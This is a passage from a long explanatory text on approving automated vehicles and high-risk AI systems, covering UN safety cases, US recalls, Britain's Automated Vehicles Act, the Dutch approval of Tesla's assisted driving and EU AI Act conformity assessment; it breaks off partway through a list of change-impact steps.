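The safety case has to cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. For the shuttle, these might be a red light, a child who runs out from behind a van, and a camera that goes blank. It also has to explain what happens at the edge of the operational design domain. If the shuttle can drive only in clear weather and fog comes down, it must bring itself to a safe stop.

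Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, notes in its comments on the draft that each automated feature needs its own safety case. A car that can drive itself on motorways and park itself would need two safety cases.

#### Review by the authority

The authority reviews the safety case and checks whether the company's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee. It can also run tests to confirm the results. For example, it might repeat 20 of the company's 5,000 scenarios on a track and add a few of its own, such as a pedestrian with a large umbrella. So few runs can't establish a failure rate, but they can reveal that the vehicle doesn't match its description in the safety case.

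Only the authority that grants the approval has these powers. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the powers would extend to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle, and Britain replied that they would not. As with ordinary cars, those countries must rely on the approving authority's review.

#### Reporting from the road

After approval, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical events, follow up with reports on serious ones, and periodically describe wider trends. Each vehicle records safety-relevant data.

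Serious crashes are rare, so regulators would like to learn from near misses too. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to documents that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. If one crash and one ordinary drive were picked at random, the crash would rank as riskier about 88% of the time based on one of these signs, the distance to the vehicle in front. That is good enough to spot early that a fleet's safety is getting worse, though it would also raise false alarms about many harmless drives.

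### How careful is a careful driver?

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) summarises the draft, which requires that a system not create unreasonable risk and that it drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than the average driver's safety, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reading messages, but nobody has measured how safely a competent and careful driver drives.

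At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the shuttle needs about 7.1 metres to stop once it starts braking at 7 metres per second squared. If a child steps out 13 metres ahead, a careful driver who reacts in half a second would stop after 12.1 metres, without hitting the child. A driver who takes three-quarters of a second to react would need 14.6 metres and would hit the child at about 17 km/h. Whether the shuttle has to avoid this collision therefore depends on the reaction time chosen to represent a careful driver.

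A truly careful driver might also have slowed down beside the parked vans. At 20 km/h, the vehicle would stop in about 6.4 metres even with the slower reaction. Britain proposed guidance in May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would let manufacturers compare their system with either a model of a reference driver or descriptions of good behaviour, as long as they explain how they made the comparison and took account of national differences.

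Consumer Reports objects that a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria, because neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can establish whether a system complies. The objection is sound for comparisons between companies, since two manufacturers could choose different reaction times and both call the result careful. But if there were a single fixed number, companies would design for it and might neglect hazards it doesn't cover, such as parked vans. The most likely remedy is for authorities to publish the reference drivers they have accepted, so that later applicants can match them.

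### Problems found since the vote

Governments began revising the rules before the rules took effect. In a paper for a meeting in October 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no instructions for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement. An authority could apply these provisions in several ways, and 60 other countries have to accept the result.

Another British paper considered whether a supplier could get an automated driving system approved as a separate technical unit and sell it to several car makers, so that each would not have to repeat the same audits. But the system's safety depends on each vehicle's brakes, camera positions and weight, so the paper suggests that some validation would still have to take place in the finished vehicle. It also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

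Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing when to brake. These systems rely less on detailed maps and can respond flexibly to traffic, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. In the shuttle described earlier, engineers could write one contract for the planner and another for the brakes. An end-to-end model has no separate planner to write a contract for, so more of the safety case has to rest on tests of the whole vehicle.

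GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Unlike a single driver's mistake, a faulty update could, for example, make 10,000 cars misread a new kind of road sign on the same morning.

Other proposals concern how a car hands control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety group, want the car to do this gradually and to take control again if the person isn't driving safely. The definition of a road user is also still open. The organisation Sentient Futures asked for it to include animals, and some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The rules already list animal behaviour among the things a system may encounter on the road.

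### The United States: certification first, recalls later

An American manufacturer certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without government approval. As of May 2026, no federal standard covered automated driving itself, according to Inside Global Tech, so the manufacturer had little to certify on that subject. Some states also require permits. California, for example, requires one before a company may test or run driverless cars on its roads.

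NHTSA's main power applies once vehicles are on the road. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the agency can require a recall, which for software usually means an over-the-air update. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. A reviewer of a safety case might have asked beforehand what the car would do if someone were underneath it, but the federal system did not require such a review by anyone outside the company.

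A recall can also fail to solve the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings its Autopilot assistance system gives inattentive drivers. Four months later, because crashes had continued, NHTSA began investigating whether the change had worked.

The American approach lets companies gain experience quickly, and the nearly 200 million driverless miles that Waymo has reported are better evidence than most safety cases could contain. But other road users have not agreed to take part in gathering that evidence. The approach also depends on the regulator learning about crashes. NHTSA has asked to renew its crash-reporting rules for three years in a reduced form (US Department of Transportation, 2026). Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well, because ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a far higher rate than ten in 100 million.

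The United States voted for the global rules but has not made a safety case compulsory. In July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended.

### Britain: a vehicle, a company and an operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from the question of who answers for the driving. It creates three roles in addition to the ordinary approval of the vehicle:

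- The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances.
- Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations.
- If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

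Suppose a woman lets her authorised car drive her along the motorway, and it breaks the speed limit. She has committed no offence, because the Act gives her immunity for the way the car drives itself. The regulator can instead fine the responsible company, require it to correct the fault, or suspend the authorisation. She remains responsible for things like insurance and her children's seat belts. If the car signals her to take over and she doesn't, she loses her immunity once the time allowed runs out.

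The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, almost the same phrase as in the UN rules. It also makes it an offence for the company to withhold or falsify relevant safety information, and lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. These provisions address a weakness of safety cases, where the applicant knows far more than the reviewer.

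Most of this has not yet been put into practice. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under separate permits. Britain also applies UN regulations, so a car approved under Regulation 185 could arrive with much of its technical evidence already reviewed. It would still need British authorisation and a company to take responsibility for it.

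### Tesla's assistance system in Europe

The most contested recent approval in Europe is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised, since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. The system can steer, brake, turn and change lanes on most kinds of road, including city streets, but it does not count as self-driving. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, stresses that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take hold of it, and a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings temporarily loses access to the system.

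#### Why it needed an exemption

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the rules for driver control assistance systems. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, current law lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but elsewhere they must keep their hands on it while a system steers. Tesla's system also departs from the rules because it can follow the speed of the surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with certainty.

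Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules do not fit. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules would require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in that authority's country until other countries choose to accept it. Approval for the whole EU requires a Commission decision, on which the member states vote. Ford obtained approval for its hands-off motorway system under Article 39.

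#### What the RDW examined

The RDW granted the provisional approval in April 2026, after more than 18 months of work. After a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, it described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff made more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected this data and reviewed the statistics.

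This is far more than a check of paperwork, and it rebuts the claim that the RDW simply believed the manufacturer. But the distance covered is still short. If comparable cars have one significant crash per million kilometres, a system that was no better would be expected to have 1.8 crashes over that distance, with a 17% chance of having none. The data could be enough to detect a difference in common events such as hard braking, but is unlikely to be enough to detect one in crashes.

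The RDW compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it. In April it nevertheless wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". It later described the system as "at least as safe as" the others. The second claim is closer to what Article 39 requires and needs less evidence, but the RDW has not published crash rates to support either claim.

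Tesla has published studies of its own, in Tesla's *Article 39*. They compare collisions with and without the system on similar types of road, but Tesla acknowledges limits in how well they control for exposure, meaning where and when people use it. To see why that matters, suppose cars crash once per million kilometres in dry weather and three times in rain, whoever is driving. If 90% of the distance with the system is dry, but only 60% of the distance without it, the rates are:

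- With the system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million kilometres
- Without it: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 crashes per million kilometres

The system appears to prevent a third of all crashes although it prevents none.

#### What 24 million kilometres can show

The RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate of relevant incidents is 3 ÷ 24 million, or one per 8 million kilometres.

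Deaths are much rarer than that. The American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about one per 148 million kilometres. At that rate, the reported 24 million kilometres would bring an average of 0.16 deaths, with an 85% chance of none. Even a system five times as deadly would have a 44% chance of no deaths over that distance. To show that it matches the American average, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (about 443 million kilometres) without a death, which is 18 times the reported distance. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, so showing that a fleet matches the Dutch average would take even more driving.

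The figure is also hard to interpret because the RDW does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. Every car had a driver who could correct the system's mistakes, so the figure reflects the combined performance of driver and system. That is the right thing to measure for an assistance system, but it would be poor evidence for removing the driver.

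The RDW does at least require Tesla to report on the system every month for the time being, instead of once a year, and it can investigate or impose measures if the data give cause for concern.

#### The safety council's objections

ETSC has been the most persistent critic. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, a template for letters to national governments, argues that no public evidence supports the RDW's claim of a road safety benefit. It adds that independent research has found no safety gain from assisted driving beyond what automatic emergency braking and other compulsory technology already provide. An earlier ETSC letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), objects that the system seems to go beyond even the planned changes to Regulation 171.

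| Objection | The RDW's position |
|---|---|
| The evidence is not public | It checked Tesla's data and ran its own tests, but the law protects commercially sensitive information |
| US authorities are investigating the American version for running red lights and failing to warn drivers | European cars use different software, so the two versions are not comparable |
| Hands-off driving in cities creates new risks | The car monitors the driver continuously and strictly |

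The second answer is reasonable, but if the versions differ too much for American failures to count, American safety figures can't count either. Tesla had shown such figures to Swedish regulators, and The Star's *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), a Reuters report, found them misleading. A Swedish official said the agency looks "beyond headline figures". ETSC suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent checking.

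On the first objection, ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reports that the RDW's general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Ordinary type approvals also stay largely confidential, and few people mind, because anyone can read the fixed limits that, for example, a headlamp has to meet. An exemption has no such published limits, so outsiders have only the authority's judgement that the system is equally safe. This makes the case for publishing at least a summary of the results much stronger.

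#### Changes before the vote

Other governments began to recognise the Dutch approval within weeks. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reported that Lithuania and Estonia had done so by early June, and that Flanders had authorised a test programme. By December nearly a dozen countries, most of them small, had followed the Netherlands.

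After France and Germany pressed for changes, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers. It also lowered the maximum amount by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, so the highest setting on an 80 km/h road fell from 120 to 88 km/h. Tesla removed the words "self-driving", which critics had called misleading, from the system's name. RDW has approved the changes.

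These improvements came from national governments after the first authority had found the system safe enough for Dutch roads, which is a reason to have several countries examine an exemption. Provisional approval also had a drawback, because thousands of people were using the earlier version while the argument went on. Regulators also came under pressure from Tesla owners, who wrote to them in such numbers that a Norwegian official complained and a Tesla manager apologised.

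EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so without either, Tesla would need support from almost every other country. On 4 December France's transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

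The committee is due to meet on 15 December, after the Commission postponed an earlier meeting (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). A vote that day is likely but not certain. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026), the Commission wants further safety changes before it grants approval. If the member states approve the system, Tesla can offer it throughout the EU. If they reject it, the Dutch approval and the national decisions that rely on it will no longer be valid.

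## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

EU type-approval law governs the approval of cars, including those driven by a learned component. The EU had no comparable rules on AI for lifts, toys or programs that rank job applicants until it adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out or arrange a conformity assessment. The assessment covers risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

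These requirements do not apply yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. It also changed what notified bodies must check and moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main rules.

### Four routes

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and biometric identification. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I.

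Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures for each kind of system. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but wrote in their own name. With the changes of July 2026, there are four main routes:

| Route | Who assesses | Typical systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | Tools for recruitment or school admissions | 2 December 2027 |
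| Notified body (Annex VII) | A notified body | Biometric systems that do not fully follow harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Product law (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever assesses the product, usually a notified body | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |
| The sector's own regime (Annex I, Section B) | The sector's usual assessors | Machinery, cars, aircraft, trains | When the sector's law adopts them, by 2 August 2028 for machinery |

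If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model by the date the high-risk rules start to apply to it, the company can keep selling identical units without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, although few companies leave such software unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

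### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended definition, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component also meets the definition, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The old definition included both tests but did not explain what a safety function was, and lawmakers worried that providers would classify too many systems as high-risk.

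The Act now adds that a system used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a lift has three learned components:

- The first watches the doorway and stops the doors from closing on a passenger. This is a safety component because of its purpose.
- The second predicts where the next passenger will be and sends the empty lift there. If it is wrong, somebody waits a little longer, so it is not a safety component.
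- The third adjusts the lift's acceleration to save electricity. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a wrong setting could throw passengers off their feet.

The provider decides what a system is for, so it might be tempted to describe a safety system as a convenience. The test based on failure should prevent this, but the provider is also the first to apply that test. A notified body that examines the lift may notice a mistake. If no outside body examines the product, the mistake may go unnoticed until an accident or an official inspection.

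Under another change, the AI inside a product does not count as high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. An example is a wireless camera that needs one solely because it might interfere with other radio signals.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Annex III covers recruitment, so the program is high-risk. The Act exempts Annex III systems that do only minor tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, unless they profile people.

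The company carries out the whole assessment itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation and decides whether the program meets each requirement for high-risk systems.
3. It checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the program match the documentation.
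4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the program in an EU database.

No notified body takes part, even if the company follows no standards. The second step is the hardest because the company has to decide what is good enough. Suppose it tests the program on 1,000 suitable women and 1,000 suitable men, and the program rejects 260 of the women and 200 of the men. The Act requires the company to look for such bias and take appropriate measures against it, but sets no limit on the difference in rejection rates. One company might retrain the program, while another might decide that a warning to employers is enough, and both could sign the same declaration.

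The company must also monitor the program after selling it. Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control includes only one check of the quality management system, with no equivalent of a notified body's repeated audits. The authorities can still investigate, but they first need a reason to single out this company.

### A biometric identification system

A second company sells cameras that compare the faces of people entering a football ground with photographs of banned supporters. Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III for which the Act can require a notified body. The provider may choose internal control instead if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements for the system. The Commission can also adopt common specifications to fill gaps in the standards. Because there is no complete set of either yet, a provider applying today would need a notified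 body.

The notified body first examines the company's quality management system, then the technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it runs its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the model before applying again. After approval, the notified body continues to audit the company and can test the system again.

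Jacobs and colleagues consider this procedure largely suitable for AI, because it covers both the system and the organisation behind it and continues after approval. They also note that it closely resembles module H1. The breast-implant maker PIP deceived its notified body for years under a similar procedure, which did not require tests of finished implants. Notified bodies' power to test the AI system directly is therefore valuable, provided they use it.

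For a few systems, the company does not choose its assessor. If it builds the face-recognition system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. In the Gujarat experiment, assigning auditors to factories was one of four changes that together made the auditors' reports far more truthful. The EU arrangement includes only part of that reform, because the company still pays directly for its assessment.

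### Diagnostic software in a medical device

A third company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, so this software is also high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body that assesses the software as a medical device also checks the AI Act's requirements, in one combined procedure. If a product also has a use listed in Annex III, the provider still follows the procedure in the product law.

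The original Act left a gap in this route because, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, the notified body had to examine the AI system's documentation but had to assess the quality management system only if the product law said so. The Commission's proposed amendment would have required the quality management assessment but dropped the compulsory examination of the documentation, so some products could have passed without anyone outside the company testing the AI.

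The final text of Article 43(3) requires both, and it adds the repeated audits required for biometric systems. The change affects medical devices less than products such as lifts, because medical device makers usually have audited quality systems already. It also gives notified bodies more to check, although the law was intended to simplify the rules.

### When the manufacturer can still assess itself

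A manufacturer does not have to use a notified body just because its product contains a high-risk AI system. Suppose a company makes an electric ride-on car for small children, with a learned component that brakes for obstacles. Under EU toy law, the company can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards, but otherwise needs a notified body. Article 43(3) of the AI Act still allows self-assessment, but only if the company also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

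Jacobs and colleagues argue that the braking system is high-risk even though this company can avoid a third-party assessment. The product rule covers only products that require such an assessment, but they argue that a system must be classified as if the manufacturer had not applied any harmonised standards. Otherwise, the condition in Article 43(3) would apply only to systems outside the high-risk category, which would make it pointless. The amended text supports them, since it describes products that contain a high-risk AI system and can still avoid a third-party assessment.

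### Who may assess AI systems

A notified body generally needs a separate designation under the AI Act before it can assess AI systems. To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, the amendments let those already notified under a product law in Section A start assessing AI systems without one. The national authority must have checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of the AI Act when it assessed them under the product law. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

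It is not entirely clear what happens after that date. According to the introductory recitals, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before the product rules apply. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying. A body that applies in time can presumably continue while it waits for a decision, but it would help if the Commission confirmed this.

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The new Annex XIV has three sets of codes, and a body states in its application which ones it wants:

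| Codes | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | AIP 0111, medical devices |
| AIB | The biometric use | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification |
| AIH | The technology | AIH 0204, systems that process images and video |

A body would need codes AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 to assess the stroke software, and AIB 0201 and AIH 0204 to assess the cameras at the football ground. The codes are a coarse guide to competence. The same technology code, AIH 0204, covers both brain scans and pictures of supporters, so the product code has to show that the body understands medicine. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, come under a code for emerging technologies.

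### A learned guard on an industrial press

A fourth company makes a safety guard for metal presses. A camera watches the area around the tool, and a neural network stops the press when it recognises a hand. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the whole system takes 0.2 seconds to stop the press, the network must recognise the hand at least 40 cm from the tool.

Until July 2026 the guard would have followed the same route as the stroke software. Lawmakers then moved machinery to Section B because they expected the AI Act and machinery law to overlap. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another.

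The guard still counts as high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements will apply to it only through machinery law. The Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Its general safety requirements will protect someone who buys a guard between those dates, but detailed rules on matters such as training data may not yet apply. EUROGIP adds that the effect of the transfer will depend on what the Commission writes.

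Who assesses the guard depends on how it learns. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This clearly covers a guard that keeps learning in the factory, but a manufacturer could argue that it does not cover a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Presses and devices that detect people are on a second list, and the manufacturer may assess products on that list itself if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. No standard under the Regulation deals with AI yet. For now, the manufacturer may instead use standards cited under the AI Act, but those are mostly missing too. So at first, even a guard that no longer learns will probably need a notified body.

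The manufacturer can then choose modules B and C, under which the notified body examines one design and the manufacturer checks later units itself. This works well for the 40 cm distance, which an engineer can check with a ruler and a timer. It is less suitable for checking whether the network will still recognise hands if workers start wearing black gloves.

### The first standard and the missing ones

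The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that it gives companies in any industry a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

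A company that follows EN 18286 should know who may approve a new version of its program and which records to keep. The standard does not specify how many strokes the diagnostic software may miss, or how many gloved hands the tests of the press guard should include. Like a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns the organisation more than the product, but it is more useful for this purpose because it was written for the Act.

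It is also unclear whether EN 18286, even as a harmonised standard, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which sets out a duty of the provider. The European Commission, in a request for AI standards, described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system. The 2026 amendments, however, refer to standards that give a presumption for providers' duties as well, so lawmakers apparently expect citation of the standard to have that effect. Either way, the maker of the football-ground cameras cannot use EN 18286 to avoid a notified body, because that option depends on standards for the system itself.

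CEN-CENELEC say that further standards will cover risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, says that another document in preparation will set out a framework for conformity assessment. These standards will settle many questions that the Act leaves open, including some about fundamental rights, so it matters who writes them. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only if the review is positive. The Ombudsman was not fully satisfied and asked for more openness about how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

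### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested how far a developer can get while the standards are missing. Their system came from RIOT, an art installation in which a camera reads the viewer's facial expressions and a film changes its story in response. In an earlier attempt they could only list the system's faults, because nobody still maintained the original software. This time they rebuilt the network so they could correct the faults.

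They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works like a long questionnaire covering six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For lack of time, they assessed only reliability and fairness. The first version failed on fairness because the data included too little information about people's age and ethnic background to measure it. After they added suitable data, technical tests revealed uneven performance and gaps in the documentation. The improved version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria in both areas.

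Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is good preparation, especially if developers use it while they can still change the system, but cannot establish legal compliance. The result also warrants some caution because the same people improved and graded the system. The Act puts emotion recognition in the same category as face recognition, so until there are standards for all the requirements, a company that wanted to sell this system would need a notified body, however thorough its own assessment was.

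### Systems built from many parts

A recruitment program may combine a language model from one company, a ranking program from another and training data from a third. The Act does not offer a separate certificate for a model or dataset that the buyer could rely on. One provider, usually the company that sells the finished system under its own name, must show that the system meets the requirements. If a medical device contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component and the manufacturer sells both under its name, the manufacturer also counts as the provider of the AI system.

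A company that uses, resells or integrates someone else's system becomes its provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on sale.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

A company can easily become the provider of a high-risk AI system by accident if it uses an existing system for a new purpose. Suppose a software firm sells a program that sorts customers' emails by urgency, and a recruitment agency uses it to sort job applications. The agency is now the provider of a high-risk system, even though the program has not changed. The agency has to assess the program without knowing what data the software firm used to train it.

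The software firm stops being the provider of that particular system, but the amended Article 25 requires it to help the agency. The firm must supply enough technical documentation for the agency to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the program can fail, and allow access for testing. This duty does not apply if the firm has clearly stated that nobody may turn its program into a high-risk system. Such a statement is easy to make, so many firms will probably include one in their terms. The agency would then have all the duties of a provider but very little of the evidence needed to meet them. It might have to stop using the program for recruitment, which is reasonable if nobody can show that the program is suitable.

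Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose product is part of it from the start must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will need to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Since the amendments, a company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

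These duties resemble a car-parts supplier's duty under ISO 26262 to write a safety manual listing assumptions for the car maker to check, but the Act leaves more of the content to negotiation. A hospital software company with ten employees may struggle to get details of the training data from a supplier a thousand times its size, even with legal backing. It also has to know what to ask for. If the contract mentions only "documentation", the company may never learn that the supplier trained the stroke model on scans from two brands of scanner, and so may not know to test it on others.

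It can also be hard to tell where one system ends and another begins. A recruitment package might contain one program that reads CVs, a second that scores them and a third that books interviews. Treating the first as a minor tool would make little sense if its mistakes determine the scores. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note from June, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification include advice on complex or interconnected systems.

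### Do product procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that the Act relies too heavily on product laws mostly written without AI in mind. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. A learned component may make a fairly harmless product more dangerous without changing its category. According to the Act's recitals, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. Machinery law partly solves the problem with its rule on self-evolving safety components, but most other product laws have no such rule.

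Jacobs and colleagues' most serious example is custom-made medical devices. EU device law puts software in class III, its highest risk class, if a wrong result could lead to a patient's death. But a manufacturer that makes such a device for one particular patient needs a notified body only if the device is an implant. Without compulsory third-party assessment, the AI in the device is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy do not apply. Jacobs and colleagues think that lawmakers probably did not intend this and should correct it urgently, but the amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged.

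Their other main objection is that several modules, including B, C, F and G, let a notified body approve a product without auditing the maker's quality management system. Examining the product may be enough for a steel cable, which the assessor can measure. A single examination reveals much less about a neural network that may perform worse when its surroundings change, so the assessor also needs to know how the maker would notice and respond. Module H1, the closest to the Act's own procedure for notified bodies, is available only for lifts and cableways.

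The final version of Article 43(3) largely addresses this second objection by adding the quality management system and repeated audits to every assessment in Section A. However, the added provisions describe the work of a notified body, and the text does not specify who does this work when a manufacturer, of toys for example, assesses its own product.

Jacobs and colleagues work for an accreditation body that oversees professional assessors, so they might favour more outside assessment. This is a reason to be careful with their general conclusions, but anyone can check the gap for custom-made devices in the text of the two laws.

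### Did the changes only buy time?

The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. In the final law, the European Union gave more practical reasons for the delay. Standards were late, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise providers and designate notified bodies. Starting the rules in August 2026 would have forced companies to comply without either, at a cost lawmakers considered unjustified.

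Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time. This criticism is fair for the CV-screening tool, whose provider gained 16 months but faces the same procedure and almost the same requirements. It goes too far for products, since machinery has moved to a different law and notified bodies have to look at more than before. But not all of these changes reduce the burden, which supports Raposo's view that the EU did not really simplify the Act.

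The extra time will help only if the remaining standards are ready by the new dates. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and did not cite any in the Official Journal until almost three and a half years later. If the rest are late, the provider of the CV-screening tool will have to decide for itself how much bias is acceptable, the maker of the football-ground cameras will need a notified body, and the toy company will not be able to assess its own product.

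## Approving changes after the first certificate

A company that obtains a certificate for an AI system will often want to change the system within months, for instance because it has new training data or a supplier has stopped making a part. But the certificate covers one particular design. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same.

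Many manufacturers therefore freeze the model. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after approval, reports that the models in medical devices on the market are generally locked. But a frozen model can become less accurate as patients, equipment or streets change. If regulators make it difficult to change a model, outdated versions stay in use, but if they make it easy, people may rely on versions that no outsider has examined.

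### Working out what a change affects

Change impact analysis is the procedure engineers use to decide how much of the earlier evidence is still valid after a change. Suppose the company that runs the driverless shuttle has to fit a new camera because the old model is no longer on sale. Its engineers would:

1. Describe the change exactly, including side effects. The new camera is sharper, but each image arrives 0.04 seconds later.
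2. Trace which claims, interfaces and assumptions depended on the old camera.
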